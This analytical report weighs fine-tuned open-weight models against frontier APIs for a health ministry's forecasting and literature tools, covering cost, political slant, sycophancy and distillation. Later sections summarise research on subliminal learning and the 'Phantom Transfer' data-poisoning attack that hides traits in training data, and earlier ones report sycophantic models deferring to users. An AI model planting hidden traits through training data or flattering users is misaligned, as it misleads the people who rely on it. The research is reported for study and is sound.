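Fine-tuning has so far done little to reduce sycophancy. Petrov and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on about 13,000 examples, most of which showed it rejecting false statements, and its failure rate fell only from 55.5 to 50.9 per cent. Telling the original model to check the statement first lowered the rate to 43.7 per cent.

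Atwell and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B to give probabilities consistent with its own earlier estimates. After training, the model's total shift towards the user's opinion, compared with being given no opinion, fell only from 1.161 to 0.776. Its extra shift towards the user's opinion, compared with a third person's, fell much further, from 1.163 to 0.120, partly because the model had begun to follow the third person's opinion as well.

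### Slant inherited from the base model

All four forecasters in the earlier comparison of training methods started from Chinese models, as did DR Tulu. Several governments and research groups have found that such models lean towards the Chinese state's account of events. CAISI, part of the US standards agency NIST, tested three DeepSeek models in 2025 and found that they repeated inaccurate Communist Party narratives four times as often as American models, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. The framing deserves some caution because NIST announced the evaluation with a statement from the Commerce Secretary that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted".

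European assessments have reached similar conclusions, however. CEPA, a policy institute, quotes Estonia's foreign intelligence service as saying that DeepSeek "conceals key information" on questions about Estonian security. The problem also varies by language. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic.

Running the model on the ministry's own servers does not remove the slant. CEIAS, a Slovak research institute, describes a study that found censorship in DeepSeek-R1's weights. Further training sometimes helps. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* that a DeepSeek model denied there was evidence of Uyghur detention camps, while a model distilled from it said there was. But the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* found that developers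 who built on Chinese models consistently struggled to remove the slant. The Swedish finding deserves more weight than one changed answer because it comes from systematic testing.

Closed American models were trained on some of the same material. Fortune (2026) describes a study in *Nature* in which Claude and GPT models reproduced distinctive phrases from Chinese state-coordinated media at rates from 3 to nearly 10 per cent. This shows that they were exposed to the material, but not that their ordinary answers are slanted.

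Nobody seems to have measured whether political slant affects forecasts or literature reviews. Slant could matter if the bird flu strain appeared in China and the model trusted official case counts too much. Training on outcomes could correct that mistake in a forecasting model if the questions included enough such outbreaks, but it could not correct it in a literature tool. The ministry could test for slant by giving the model identical evidence about an outbreak, changing only the country, and comparing the probabilities. It should repeat the test in each language its staff use.

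### Control over versions and responsibility for testing

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because it had made ChatGPT too flattering. OpenAI later acknowledged that it had not tested the update specifically for sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues cite the rollback as a sign that sycophancy can go unnoticed until after release.

The episode is weaker evidence against APIs than it first appears, because the update went to ChatGPT. API customers can often choose a dated version of a model, which is meant to stay the same until the vendor retires it. A vendor's app and API can also behave very differently. Klem and Peters found that DeepSeek took both sides of a quarrel in 82.3 per cent of cases through the API and 43.0 per cent in the app, whereas ChatGPT's rate was 24.2 percentage points higher in the app than through the API. Tests of a chatbot are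 therefore a poor guide to how a tool a ministry builds on the API will behave.

Open weights still give firmer control over model versions. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of medical sycophancy, used open-weight models partly to keep the same versions through 1.2 million trials. A ministry could do the same and, years later, show an inquiry exactly which model it had used.

A builder can also try to reduce sycophancy by changing a model's internal activity. Yang and colleagues found a pattern of activity associated with sycophancy and subtracted it while three models generated text. On 20 test prompts, OLMo 3's sycophancy score fell from 27.2 to 16.2 out of 100. The other two models improved by less, and those changes could be due to chance.

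In return, the builder takes over testing that a frontier company would otherwise do. The original developer's safety tests no longer cover the model after fine-tuning, so the builder has to check sycophancy, refusals and slant again. Some of this is fairly easy, since Pulipaka and colleagues published their scenarios, simulated user and judge. With 390 conversations, the margin of error is about five percentage points, so the test can detect serious damage but not a small decline. Testing for dangerous biological advice takes expertise that a small team may not have. A builder who retrains every three months to keep up with new base models would have to repeat all these checks each time.

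## What each base costs and who is paid

A builder who fine-tunes a model has to pay for training, testing and upkeep however few people use the tool. In return, each query usually costs much less than it would through a frontier API. The specialized model pays for itself after N queries:

N = F ÷ (a − s)

Here F is the fixed cost, a is the price of a query through the API, and s is the cost of the same query on the specialized model.

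### DR Tulu's break-even point

Shao and colleagues published both the training time and the cost per query of DR Tulu, the 8B literature-research model. The imitation stage took 136 GPU-hours (hours on one Nvidia H100 chip), and reinforcement learning took roughly 9,700 more, over 25 days on 16 chips. At an assumed rent of $2.50 per GPU-hour, training would cost about $24,600.

A query then costs about $0.0019, compared with $0.29 for GPT-5 with search and $1.80 for OpenAI Deep Research. Dividing $24,600 by the savings per query, $0.288 and $1.798, gives break-even points of about 85,000 and 14,000 queries. The table repeats the calculation for two rental prices from late 2026 and adds a cheaper alternative, Gemini 3 Pro with search.

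| Rent per GPU-hour | Training compute | Against Gemini 3 Pro ($0.13) | Against GPT-5 ($0.29) | Against OpenAI Deep Research ($1.80) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.50 (assumed) | $24,600 | 192,000 queries | 85,000 | 14,000 |
| $2.95 | $29,000 | 227,000 | 101,000 | 16,000 |
| $4.50 | $44,300 | 346,000 | 154,000 | 25,000 |

EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) lists the H100 at $2.95 on 28 November. The cloud company Nebius has charged $4.50 since October for chips rented without a long contract, up from $3.85, according to TMTPost's Chinese news item *GPU租赁最高涨21%*.

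An analyst who asks 20 questions on each of 220 working days sends 4,400 queries a year. At those prices, her ministry would pay about $1,300 a year for GPT-5 with search, or about $7,900 for OpenAI Deep Research. The savings over GPT-5 would take 19 years to cover the $24,600, and the model would be out of date long before then. Training a model like DR Tulu to save money makes sense only for a tool with many users.

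The ministry does not have to train one, however. Ai2 and its partners have already paid for DR Tulu, and anyone can download it. For a user who takes the model as it is, F is only the cost of setup and testing.

### What the training bill leaves out

The 9,836 GPU-hours cover only the final version. Shao and colleagues also trained several intermediate models to compare rubrics and training data, and they cut one comparison short because of the expense. A team can skip some of this work by following their published recipe, but probably not if its task is new.

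Training also used paid services. At each of 1,900 steps, the model wrote eight answers to each of 32 questions, or about 486,000 answers in all. GPT-4.1 mini graded the answers, and the larger GPT-4.1 wrote new criteria for each group of eight. Suppose, for illustration, that each answer needed ten grades at a tenth of a cent each, and that each group cost ten cents to read. The total would be about $11,000, all paid to OpenAI, which would earn the same amount from 38,000 queries to GPT-5 with search.

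Search was cheap by comparison. The model made three or four tool calls per answer during training. Even if every call had gone to the paid Google search service, at $0.00075 each, the total would have been about $1,300. The outside services' rate limits also slowed the run because they left chips idle, and adding more chips did not speed it up. At one point the team ran out of search credits, and the model trained for a while on error messages but still improved.

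Idle servers can cost far more. The $0.0019 assumes that a hosting company runs the model at the going price for ordinary Qwen3-8B. Hosts can charge so little for a popular model because many customers share the same servers. A private fine-tune may have only one customer, and a ministry with confidential files may need its own server anyway. One H100 rented all year at $2.95 an hour costs about $26,000. The cost per query then depends almost entirely on how busy it is:

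| Queries a year | Server cost per query |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | $2.58 |
| 100,000 | $0.26 |
| 1,000,000 | $0.026 |

At 10,000 queries a year, the small model costs more per query than OpenAI Deep Research. Shao and colleagues put the cost at $0.00008 per query for a user who has already paid for the hardware, but that figure includes only search fees.

Even on busy commercial servers, generating a token costs more than the server's full speed would suggest. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* estimates the hardware rent for generating a million tokens with gpt-oss-120b. On an H100, the estimate is $0.27 at full use and $0.64 in a more realistic base case. Across the four chips and two models compared, the base-case cost is 2.4 to 3.1 times the cost at full use.

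Staff are probably the largest item. Suppose the specialized model needs half an engineer's time beyond what an API-based tool would need, at $100,000 a year. With one training run a year, one dedicated chip and the grading estimate above, the annual bill is:

| Item | Annual cost |
|---|---|
| Final training run, at $2.95 per GPU-hour | $29,000 |
| Grading and writing criteria | $11,000 |
| Half an engineer | $100,000 |
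| One H100, rented all year | $26,000 |
| Total | $166,000 |

The tool now needs about 570,000 queries a year to break even against GPT-5, or 92,000 against OpenAI Deep Research. Retraining every three months raises the GPT-5 figure to nearly a million. These numbers are rough because a stable tool may need less than half an engineer's time, while one that needs new biosecurity tests after every retrain may need more. But with any plausible salary included, the break-even point is several times higher than when only GPU-hours are counted.

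The price of a query can also matter less than the time a person spends checking the answer. If an analyst costs her employer $60 an hour, one minute of her time costs more than three queries to GPT-5 with search. DR Tulu's precise citations could save her a minute of checking, but its weaker conclusions on medical questions could add many more.

### What a forecast costs

The price gap is similar for forecasting. In *Do Your Own Research*, each forecast used about 36,000 input tokens and 2,200 output tokens, whichever model produced it. At August 2026 list prices, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, or about $0.24 per forecast. The fine-tuned Qwen model cost $0.25 and $0.75 per million on the platform that trained it, or about $0.011 per forecast. Input accounts for roughly three quarters of the Opus cost, so builders can save a good deal by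 supplying fewer or shorter articles, without changing the base.

Each forecast on the smaller model saves about $0.23, so recovering every $10,000 of fixed cost takes about 44,000 forecasts. Training a forecaster can be fairly cheap. OpenForecaster-8B's final run took about 1,000 H100-hours, which would cost $2,950 at the late-November rental rate. If the saving per forecast were the same, about 13,000 forecasts would recover that amount, excluding staff and the other costs.

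The twentyfold difference in price comes partly from comparing a small model with a large one. Ornn compared eleven open-weight and eight closed models at equal scores on Artificial Analysis' index of general ability. The cheapest open-weight model that reached a given score typically completed a task for about a fifth of the price of a comparable closed one. At some scores the closed model was cheaper, and no open-weight model in the sample reached the highest scores. Ornn sells data on chip and token prices, so it has some interest in an active market for rented chips, but its finding that closed models are sometimes cheaper makes the comparison more credible.

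These prices change quickly. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that token prices and chip rents moved in opposite directions during the year. Rents rose for most of 2026, so training became more expensive while the API it competes with became cheaper. If the price of GPT-5 with search halved and H100 rent rose from $2.50 to $2.95, DR Tulu's break-even point would rise from 85,000 queries to about 203,000. A similar fall in the price of hosting small models would barely lower the break-even point, because that price is already close to zero.

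It is too early to plan on cheaper training, though the rise in chip rents may be ending. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus of chips in late November, but EconoTimes reported weekly rent increases that month for three of the four chips it tracked.

### Where the money goes

Companies that rent out chips earn money from either kind of base, because frontier companies and hosts of open-weight models both need chips. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported in spring 2026 that H100 rental prices had risen by 40 per cent. It attributed the surge in demand to Claude, to open models such as GLM and Kimi, and to newly raised capital at AI companies. A ministry that switches from Claude to GLM still adds to the demand for chips, although a small model needs fewer.

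Some of that demand can go to older hardware. Ornn estimates that running gpt-oss-120b costs less than half as much on Nvidia's A100, announced in 2020, as on its successor, the H100. Frontier companies mostly want newer chips for training, so a tool that runs on A100s competes with them less for chips. But Ornn argues that demand for open-weight models can keep older chips earning rent for longer. That would make new chips a safer investment and so help pay for the next generation of data centres. The share of listed A100s that customers were renting rose from 74 to 90 per cent between March and September 2026, though Ornn does not claim to have shown that open-weight models caused the rise.

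Hosting companies, unlike frontier companies, have to compete to serve the same model weights. In September 2026 several popular open-weight models each had 18 to 22 hosts on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, and the most expensive host charged between 1.8 and 5.6 times as much as the cheapest. Hosts differ in reliability and may run compressed versions of a model, so the lowest price may not buy the same service. Still, no single host can count on a builder's money the way the owner of a closed model can. Nvidia, the chip maker, is in a stronger position than the hosts, and in the same month it acquired Hugging Face, the main site for downloading open weights.

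The developer of an open-weight model may earn nothing from a particular tool, but it gains users, a reputation and other people's improvements to its model. Nearly all the specialized models in the earlier comparisons started from a general model by a company that also builds agents. These general models include Alibaba's Qwen, Zhipu's GLM, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma. DeepSeek, another popular source of open weights, also builds general agents. Every published success with Qwen advertises the model, and some readers will pay Alibaba's cloud business to run it.

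It is hard to say how much this adoption is worth to the developers. A company that gives a model away presumably expects some return, but it has already paid for the training, and another download does not fund the next run as an API fee can. gpt-oss is therefore a reasonable choice for someone who wants to give frontier companies less money, even though OpenAI made it. Someone who wants to avoid helping any developer of general agents would need a base from an organisation that does not build them. Ai2's fully open OLMo models come closer, but Ai2 also trains and publishes agents, including DR Tulu.

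Research on specialized models also has financial ties to frontier companies. In *Do Your Own Research*, cloud credits from Amazon and Google paid for the tests of the frontier models. At list price, running Opus 4.5 on all 265 questions would have cost about $64. The leak filter also called Claude Haiku through Amazon's Bedrock service, but that expense ends with training because a live forecasting tool doesn't need the filter.

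### A million forecasts a year

The operator of a tool that makes a million forecasts a year at $0.24 each pays Anthropic $240,000. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). That is about $128,000 a minute, so the operator's annual bill equals less than two minutes of revenue. One analyst's GPT-5 bill of $1,300 a year would be negligible to the provider.

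Revenue may also help a company raise capital, because investors value a growing company at several times its sales. *How Much Does It Cost to Offset an LLM Subscription?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a simple model of this effect. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members worry about AI risk.) The post's central guess is that a dollar of revenue adds $7 to a company's valuation, and that companies raise 5 to 20 per cent of their valuation as capital. On those assumptions, the $240,000 would lead to between $84,000 and $336,000 of extra spending, both tiny amounts compared with Anthropic's quarterly revenue.

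Those who want to withhold the money can fairly answer that no boycott would start if each customer considered only their own bill. But it would take about 2,800 tools of this size to make up 1 per cent of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, and there may not be that many serious forecasting tools in the world. Government purchasing could matter more. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, reportedly worth $200 million, equals the annual bills of more than 800 such tools. A rule covering all of a government's AI purchases would therefore have more effect than the choice of base for its forecasting software.

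Refusing to pay a frontier vendor can also influence people outside the transaction, provided they know the reason. If a ministry moves to an open-weight model without explanation, the vendor will probably assume it wanted a lower price or more privacy. Other ministries and the press may take notice if the ministry announces that it will not fund the development of general agents. A specialized tool that works well also gives other buyers an alternative, which a cancelled subscription does not.

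Some customers are worth more to a company than they pay. Elicit was probably one in 2021, when few people had seen a useful product built on GPT-3 and a well-regarded research tool helped show what the API could do. A health ministry could have similar value today as a reference when a frontier company approaches other governments. This is probably the best reason to think a small buyer's choice matters, but it applies to few buyers, and less than it did in 2021, because by late 2026 frontier companies have plenty of prestigious customers.

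### Boycotts, offsets and defences of paying

The public dispute over paying frontier companies is mostly about personal subscriptions, which typically cost $20 a month. The best-known campaign, QuitGPT, asks people to cancel ChatGPT. In the Irish Examiner's *Quit ChatGPT now, your subscription is bankrolling authoritarianism*, the historian Rutger Bregman argues that OpenAI is vulnerable because it is on course to lose $14 billion in the year and its market share is falling. He hopes cancellations will speed up its decline and send a signal to the rest of Silicon Valley.

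Bregman's reasons are political. In a post quoted in the forum thread *bregman makes a strong case for boycotting chat gpt*, he cites the Pentagon contract and a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a group that supports Donald Trump. He compares the campaign to the Montgomery bus boycott, which targeted one bus company in one city instead of segregation everywhere. By this reasoning, a boycott should target a single company, so that customers can easily join and the lost business hurts the company.

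That strategy fits poorly with the case for specialized models. Someone who leaves ChatGPT for Claude has fully joined the QuitGPT boycott but still pays for general agents. In *cancelling gpt subscription*, an earlier discussion, one participant considers dropping to OpenAI's free version and keeping a paid Anthropic account. A boycott of all frontier companies would avoid this problem, but each customer would have to give up more, and no single company would have a reason to change its behaviour.

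Other customers have cancelled over safety. In *what would stop you from paying for an llm*, one user describes leaving ChatGPT after two safety-minded employees, Jan Leike and Daniel Kokotajlo, left OpenAI. While they worked there, he reasoned that well-informed people with views like his didn't think the company was terrible, so paying $20 a month was probably fine. He took their departure as the best warning they knew how to give. Another participant suspects that subscriptions matter to OpenAI mainly as proof of growth and willingness to pay, and that the money itself is probably irrelevant to its strategy. If so, free users counted in the growth figures may also help the company a little.

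Defenders of paying argue that people working on important problems should have good tools. In *cancelling gpt subscription*, a participant suggests that users pay for ChatGPT and also donate to AI safety. Because safety work receives much less money than AI development, the donation would probably more than make up for the harm of paying for the subscription. By this reasoning, users should cancel if the tool is not worth the combined price of the subscription and the donation.

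In *Donation offsets for ChatGPT Plus subscriptions*, Ladish (2023) expected to spend $480 on ChatGPT over two years. To offset this, he decided to give $240 each to GovAI, which studies AI governance, and MIRI, which works on the risks of advanced AI. He had no strong view on whether offsetting is right in general, but thought it was better than contributing to a harm and doing nothing, and a useful way to notice the contribution. One objection in the discussion of his post is that donors should give wherever their money does the most good, whatever harm they have caused. The reply is that a public, costly commitment shows others that someone cares about the problem, which makes it easier to act together, much as vegetarianism does.

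The offset model estimates how much money for safety work would cancel the harm from a dollar of revenue to a frontier company. It divides the estimated extra spending caused by that dollar by frontier companies' expected total spending in 2026 ($66 billion), then multiplies the result by the cost of cancelling all the harm those companies do. For example, if a dollar of revenue leads to 70 cents of spending and $5 billion of safety work would cancel all the harm, the offset is 0.70 ÷ 66 billion × 5 billion, or about 5 cents. With a range of values for each input, the median offset is 6 cents per dollar and the mean is 87 cents, because a small chance of very large harm raises the average.

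The post's author has "no clue" what cancelling the harm would cost, and the answer depends largely on that cost. The spending estimate of $66 billion is also out of date, since Anthropic alone took in more than a quarter of that amount in three months of 2026. A larger total makes each customer's share smaller, but presumably also makes the harm more expensive to cancel. The author also suggests that giving money to Anthropic might do good, if Anthropic is the least unsafe of the companies and gains on the others. The author pays for Claude and decided to donate a dollar for every dollar spent.

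For the million-forecast tool, the model's median and mean give donations of about $14,000 and $209,000 a year. Based on the $166,000 estimate for a model like DR Tulu, building and running a specialized model could cost about as much as the higher donation. A builder who cares only about the effect of the money could therefore use the frontier API and donate, which also keeps access to the frontier model where it is better. The specialized model has the financial advantage if someone else has already trained it or if many tools share the cost.

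## Dependence on frontier models through distillation and synthetic data

Most published specialized models depend to some degree on frontier models to write or select their training data, although the case for specialized models is based on the assumption that they do not. A small model running on a ministry's own server sends no text to a frontier company, but GPT-5 may have written the examples it was trained on, and Claude may have selected its training documents.

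Engineers call it distillation when one model, the student, learns from the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, the teacher. Synthetic data is a wider term for any training material that a model wrote. A stronger model can contribute in several ways:

- It can write answers for the student to copy, or whole work sessions that include the searches and the reasoning.
- It can grade the student's own attempts. The student never sees the grader's words, but it learns what the grader rewards.
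- It can write the practice questions, or decide which questions and documents the student gets.
- It can have taught the starting model. A builder who downloads such a model inherits the teacher's influence without having paid for it.

### The suppliers of six models

| Specialized model | Starting weights | Help from other models in training | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | Qwen3-8B | GPT-5 wrote 16,000 sessions, GPT-4.1 wrote rubrics | Grades from GPT-4.1 mini |
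| OpenScholar-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B wrote questions, answers and comments | None (imitation only) |
| The 14B forecaster of Turtel and colleagues | A Qwen model that had imitated DeepSeek-R1 | A proprietary system wrote 100,000 extra questions | Event outcomes |
| OpenForecaster-8B | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-v3 wrote questions, Llama-4-Maverick filtered them | Answers in news articles, matched by Qwen3-4B |
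| Mantic's forecaster | gpt-oss-120b | Unnamed models wrote questions | Event outcomes |
| The forecaster in *Do Your Own Research* | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Claude Haiku filtered search results | Market outcomes |

DR Tulu depends most on a single company, OpenAI. Shao and colleagues gave GPT-5 search tools and a web browser and had it work through each entire question. They discarded sessions in the wrong format and, for questions with a short known answer, sessions with a wrong answer. OpenAI's models then supplied the rubrics and grades for reinforcement learning. Most of the long questions, however, came from people who had typed them into search chatbots or the OpenScholar demo.

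OpenScholar-8B was also trained by distillation, but from a teacher model that anyone can download. To train the reranker, Asai and colleagues had another open-weight model, the older Llama 3 70B, rate passages for relevance from 1 to 5, and excluded those rated 3.

Turtel and colleagues built their 14B forecaster from a model that DeepSeek had already trained on 800,000 samples, largely of R1's reasoning. They also used OpenAI's o3, but only to remove test questions whose news articles revealed later events, so it did not affect the forecaster's weights.

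Chandak and colleagues used DeepSeek-v3 to write most of the questions for OpenForecaster, though they could have used a stronger model. For their small validation set they used OpenAI's o4-mini-high, which followed instructions better but cost about ten times as much. It produced a usable question from about 41 per cent of articles, compared with roughly a quarter for DeepSeek-v3, so each usable question cost about six times as much. That would have been hard to justify for 52,000 questions.

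Mantic's guest post for Thinking Machines does not name the models that wrote its questions. It compares its method to two published ones, *Future-as-Label* and *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026). The second relies heavily on frontier models. Three copies of a Gemini 3 Pro agent look up each outcome, Claude Opus 4.5 decides when they disagree, and Claude Haiku 4.5 checks for duplicate questions. Mantic may have used other models to write its questions, but its starting weights certainly came from a frontier company, OpenAI. These models follow OpenAI's safety policies by default, according to its safety page, *gpt-oss*.

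The dependence in *Do Your Own Research* is the easiest to remove. The team tested five models on whether to keep or drop a search result, and only Claude Haiku made no mistakes. The paper reports that the other four, three of them open-weight, dropped some valid evidence but did not let outcomes through. A builder could use one of the open-weight models and accept less evidence in training.

### When a model reads the outcome

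Turtel and colleagues describe learning in *Future-as-Label* as "driven entirely by realized outcomes". But Gemini 2.5 Flash records those outcomes, so its mistakes become part of the reward. If it records the wrong outcome in a share e of cases, in either direction, a forecaster trained with a proper score learns to predict what Gemini will record:

p = q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e

Here q is the true chance of the event. Bosse and colleagues had an expert check 100 of their system's recorded outcomes. Two were reversed, and two more belonged to questions the system should have cancelled. With e at 2 per cent, a true chance of 10 per cent becomes a forecast of about 12 per cent, which hardly matters, but a true chance of 1 per cent becomes about 3 per cent. That threefold exaggeration is serious for a ministry that worries about rare disasters. However, two errors in 100 are too few to estimate the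 rate precisely, and the rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash may be higher or lower.

People can do this work instead. The expert averaged 13 minutes per question, so checking 5,120 training questions, the number in *Future-as-Label*, would take about 1,100 hours. Prediction market questions are a good choice for training where there are enough of them, because the markets have already recorded the outcomes.

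### Paying a teacher once

If each of DR Tulu's 16,000 training sessions cost $0.29, the price of a benchmark query to GPT-5 with search, the teacher's work came to

16,000 × $0.29 = $4,640

This estimate assumes that the team kept every session and paid the full price. If half the sessions failed the checks, the bill would be about $9,300. The set's short questions probably cost less than the benchmark's, but the written reasoning the team requested made sessions longer. A reasonable range is therefore $3,000 to $10,000.

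Adding the earlier illustrative estimate of $11,000 for grading and rubrics brings the payment to OpenAI to about $15,600 per training run. It exceeds what users would have paid OpenAI for the same work through the API unless they send more than

$15,600 ÷ $0.29 ≈ 54,000 queries

before the builder repeats the process. The ministry's one analyst sends far fewer. If the ministry trained its own model by this recipe every year to avoid paying OpenAI, it would pay OpenAI twelve times as much as her queries to GPT-5 would cost. Every user who downloads DR Tulu instead spreads the original payment more thinly.

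A builder can reuse old sessions to train a new base model, so updating the tool does not always require buying more. But the old sessions become less useful as base models improve. Once a new open-weight model does research better than GPT-5 did in 2025, training it to imitate those sessions could make it worse. The builder then needs a newer teacher model or has to rely on reinforcement learning alone.

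Someone who objects to frontier development may care less about the payment than about the method's dependence on frontier models. If specialized models are good only because someone else spent billions on the teacher model, they are not an independent alternative to general models. This is a fair criticism of DR Tulu as a template for future development. It is a weaker objection to using the tool now, because GPT-5 already exists and training on its old sessions does not require anyone to build its successor. A useful experiment would be to regenerate the 16,000 sessions with a strong open-weight model such as GLM-5.2, repeat the training, and measure how much the scores fall.

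### What imitation can teach

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), by Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues at Berkeley, is the classic warning about imitating a stronger model. They trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70 per cent of these models' answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. But on tests of knowledge, coding and reasoning, the models closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT. They had learned its confident, well-organised style but not its factual knowledge, so readers who did not check the answers overrated them.

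The same study found that imitation worked much better on one narrow task, when the examples closely resembled the test questions. Specialized models fit this case, so the study's negative conclusions about copying a general assistant only partly apply to them.

DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 made distillation look more promising for reasoning. R1's outputs show the working as well as the answer, and DeepSeek could check many of the answers before using them as training data. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's outputs solved 72.6 per cent of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 47.0 per cent for the same base model trained with reinforcement learning alone. Base models by then also contained far more mathematical knowledge than those of 2023, which gave the distilled reasoning more to draw on.

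DR Tulu's results suggest that imitation still teaches methods more readily than facts. *DR-Tulu-SFT-8B*, rl-research's page for the version trained only by imitation, reports scores on short questions with search allowed throughout. Imitation raised the score from 44.0 to 66.5 on questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, but only from 70.5 to 75.5 on SimpleQA, which mostly tests single obscure facts. Chaining searches is a procedure that a student model can copy, unlike knowing an obscure fact. However, SimpleQA also left less room for improvement, because the model could already answer most of its questions with search.

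Copying reasoning has become harder since R1 because frontier companies now tend to hide it. GPT-5's API does not reveal the model's reasoning, so Shao and colleagues prompted GPT-5 to write "mock thinking" before each search and answer. They trained DR Tulu on this mock thinking, which may differ from GPT-5's actual reasoning.

Imitation also copies the teacher's mistakes. The student's average loss is

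H(T) + KL(T ‖ S)

where H(T) measures how varied the teacher's outputs are, and KL(T ‖ S) measures how far the student's probabilities S differ from the teacher's T. The student can reduce only the second term, which is zero when it behaves exactly like the teacher. If a teacher says 90 per cent about events that happen 70 per cent of the time, a perfect student says 90 per cent too. Training on outcomes has no such ceiling, which is how the 14B forecaster could start from a distilled model and still overtake o1.

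Builders can try to make a student model better than its teacher by training it on only the teacher's best outputs. This works for mathematics but is risky for forecasts. Suppose an event has a 70 per cent chance of happening, and the teacher forecasts 70 and 90 per cent equally often. If the builder keeps whichever forecast scores better, they keep the 90 when the event happens and the 70 when it does not. The student then learns an average forecast of 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 70 = 84 per cent, which is further from the true chance than the teacher's average of 80. Halawi and colleagues, in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024), ran into this problem when they trained a model on forecasts that had beaten the crowd's. They limited it by discarding any forecast more than 15 percentage points from the crowd's.

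### Traits in unrelated data

A student model can also pick up a trait that nobody can see in the training data. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything that was not a plain list, then trained a fresh copy of the model on the numbers. The original model named the owl as its favourite animal about 12 per cent of the time, and the student did so more than 60 per cent of the time. Number lists from a misaligned teacher made some students give violent or hostile answers, even after the team filtered out numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

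The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. A short calculation shows why shared starting weights matter. Let Δ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and J the matrix that translates small changes in weights into changes in output on the training prompts. If the student starts from the same weights and takes one small step towards the teacher's outputs, with squared error as the loss, its weights change by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

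Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖²

which is never negative. Whatever the prompts are about, the student moves towards the teacher or at right angles to it, and never away. With different starting weights, Δ has no such meaning for the student.

*Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2025), by Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, traced much of subliminal learning to a small share of tokens where teacher models with different traits would have made different choices. The effect was fragile, and paraphrasing the data usually suppressed it. *Phantom Transfer* (2026), by Draganov and colleagues, however, adapted the method into a deliberate attack that used ordinary text, worked across different models and survived complete paraphrasing.

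Accidental inheritance is a small worry for DR Tulu, because GPT-5 and Qwen3-8B do not share starting weights. A ministry trying to save money might well take a greater risk by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B into a research assistant and having it write the training data for the next copy of Qwen3-8B. If the first copy had become sycophantic, the second could inherit the sycophancy from summaries that look sound. Using a teacher from another model family avoids most of this risk, but any student can still learn visible bias, such as political slant in an account of an outbreak, from its training data.

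### Terms against competing models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all prohibit customers from using their services to develop competing models. OpenAI's rule concerns the use of its models' output. Anthropic's is broader and also covers building a competing product. The open-weight developers are more permissive. DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that allows distillation, and Meta has allowed it since Llama 3.1 on condition that the new model's name begins with "Llama".

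Whether a reasoning-support tool counts as competing depends on what it does and who gets it. OpenAI's business terms have included an exception for models that classify or organise data, provided the customer does not distribute them. This exception would probably cover a ministry that used GPT to label outbreak reports and trained a private classifier on the labels. A published research assistant trained on GPT-5's sessions is much closer to what the terms forbid. DR Tulu does the same job as OpenAI Deep Research, and its developers compare the two directly. On an ordinary reading, the terms prohibit such a model unless OpenAI has given permission. Using Claude to filter documents for a forecaster is easier to defend because none of Claude's text enters the forecaster's weights, though Anthropic's broader wording leaves some doubt.

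These terms bind OpenAI's customers, and a ministry that only downloads DR Tulu has not used OpenAI's service to build anything. The model's Apache 2.0 licence permits nearly any use, although rl-research describes the version trained only by imitation as intended for research and education.

Builders also have to consider how their requests look to the vendor. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method" that frontier companies use to make cheaper versions of their own models. It identifies abuse by huge volumes of repetitive prompts that target one narrow ability, often from hundreds of accounts. A builder who requests 16,000 literature reviews from a single legitimate account matches part of that description. Anthropic is also developing safeguards intended to make its models' outputs less useful for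 illicit distillation without degrading them for legitimate customers. Even so, a builder who plans to buy new sessions every year cannot be sure that future teacher models will be as useful as GPT-5 was.

### The distillation disputes of 2026

A builder who never uses a frontier API may still start from a model whose developer did. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of extracting Claude's abilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. Some of DeepSeek's requests asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers and to grade answers against rubrics, a job GPT-4.1 mini did for DR Tulu. MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

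The accusations then spread to the other main suppliers of open weights:

- In June, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory of the largest such campaign it knew of. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, report that Alibaba had not responded to their newspaper, the state-run Global Times. They quote Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the claims an attempt to "kick away the ladder".
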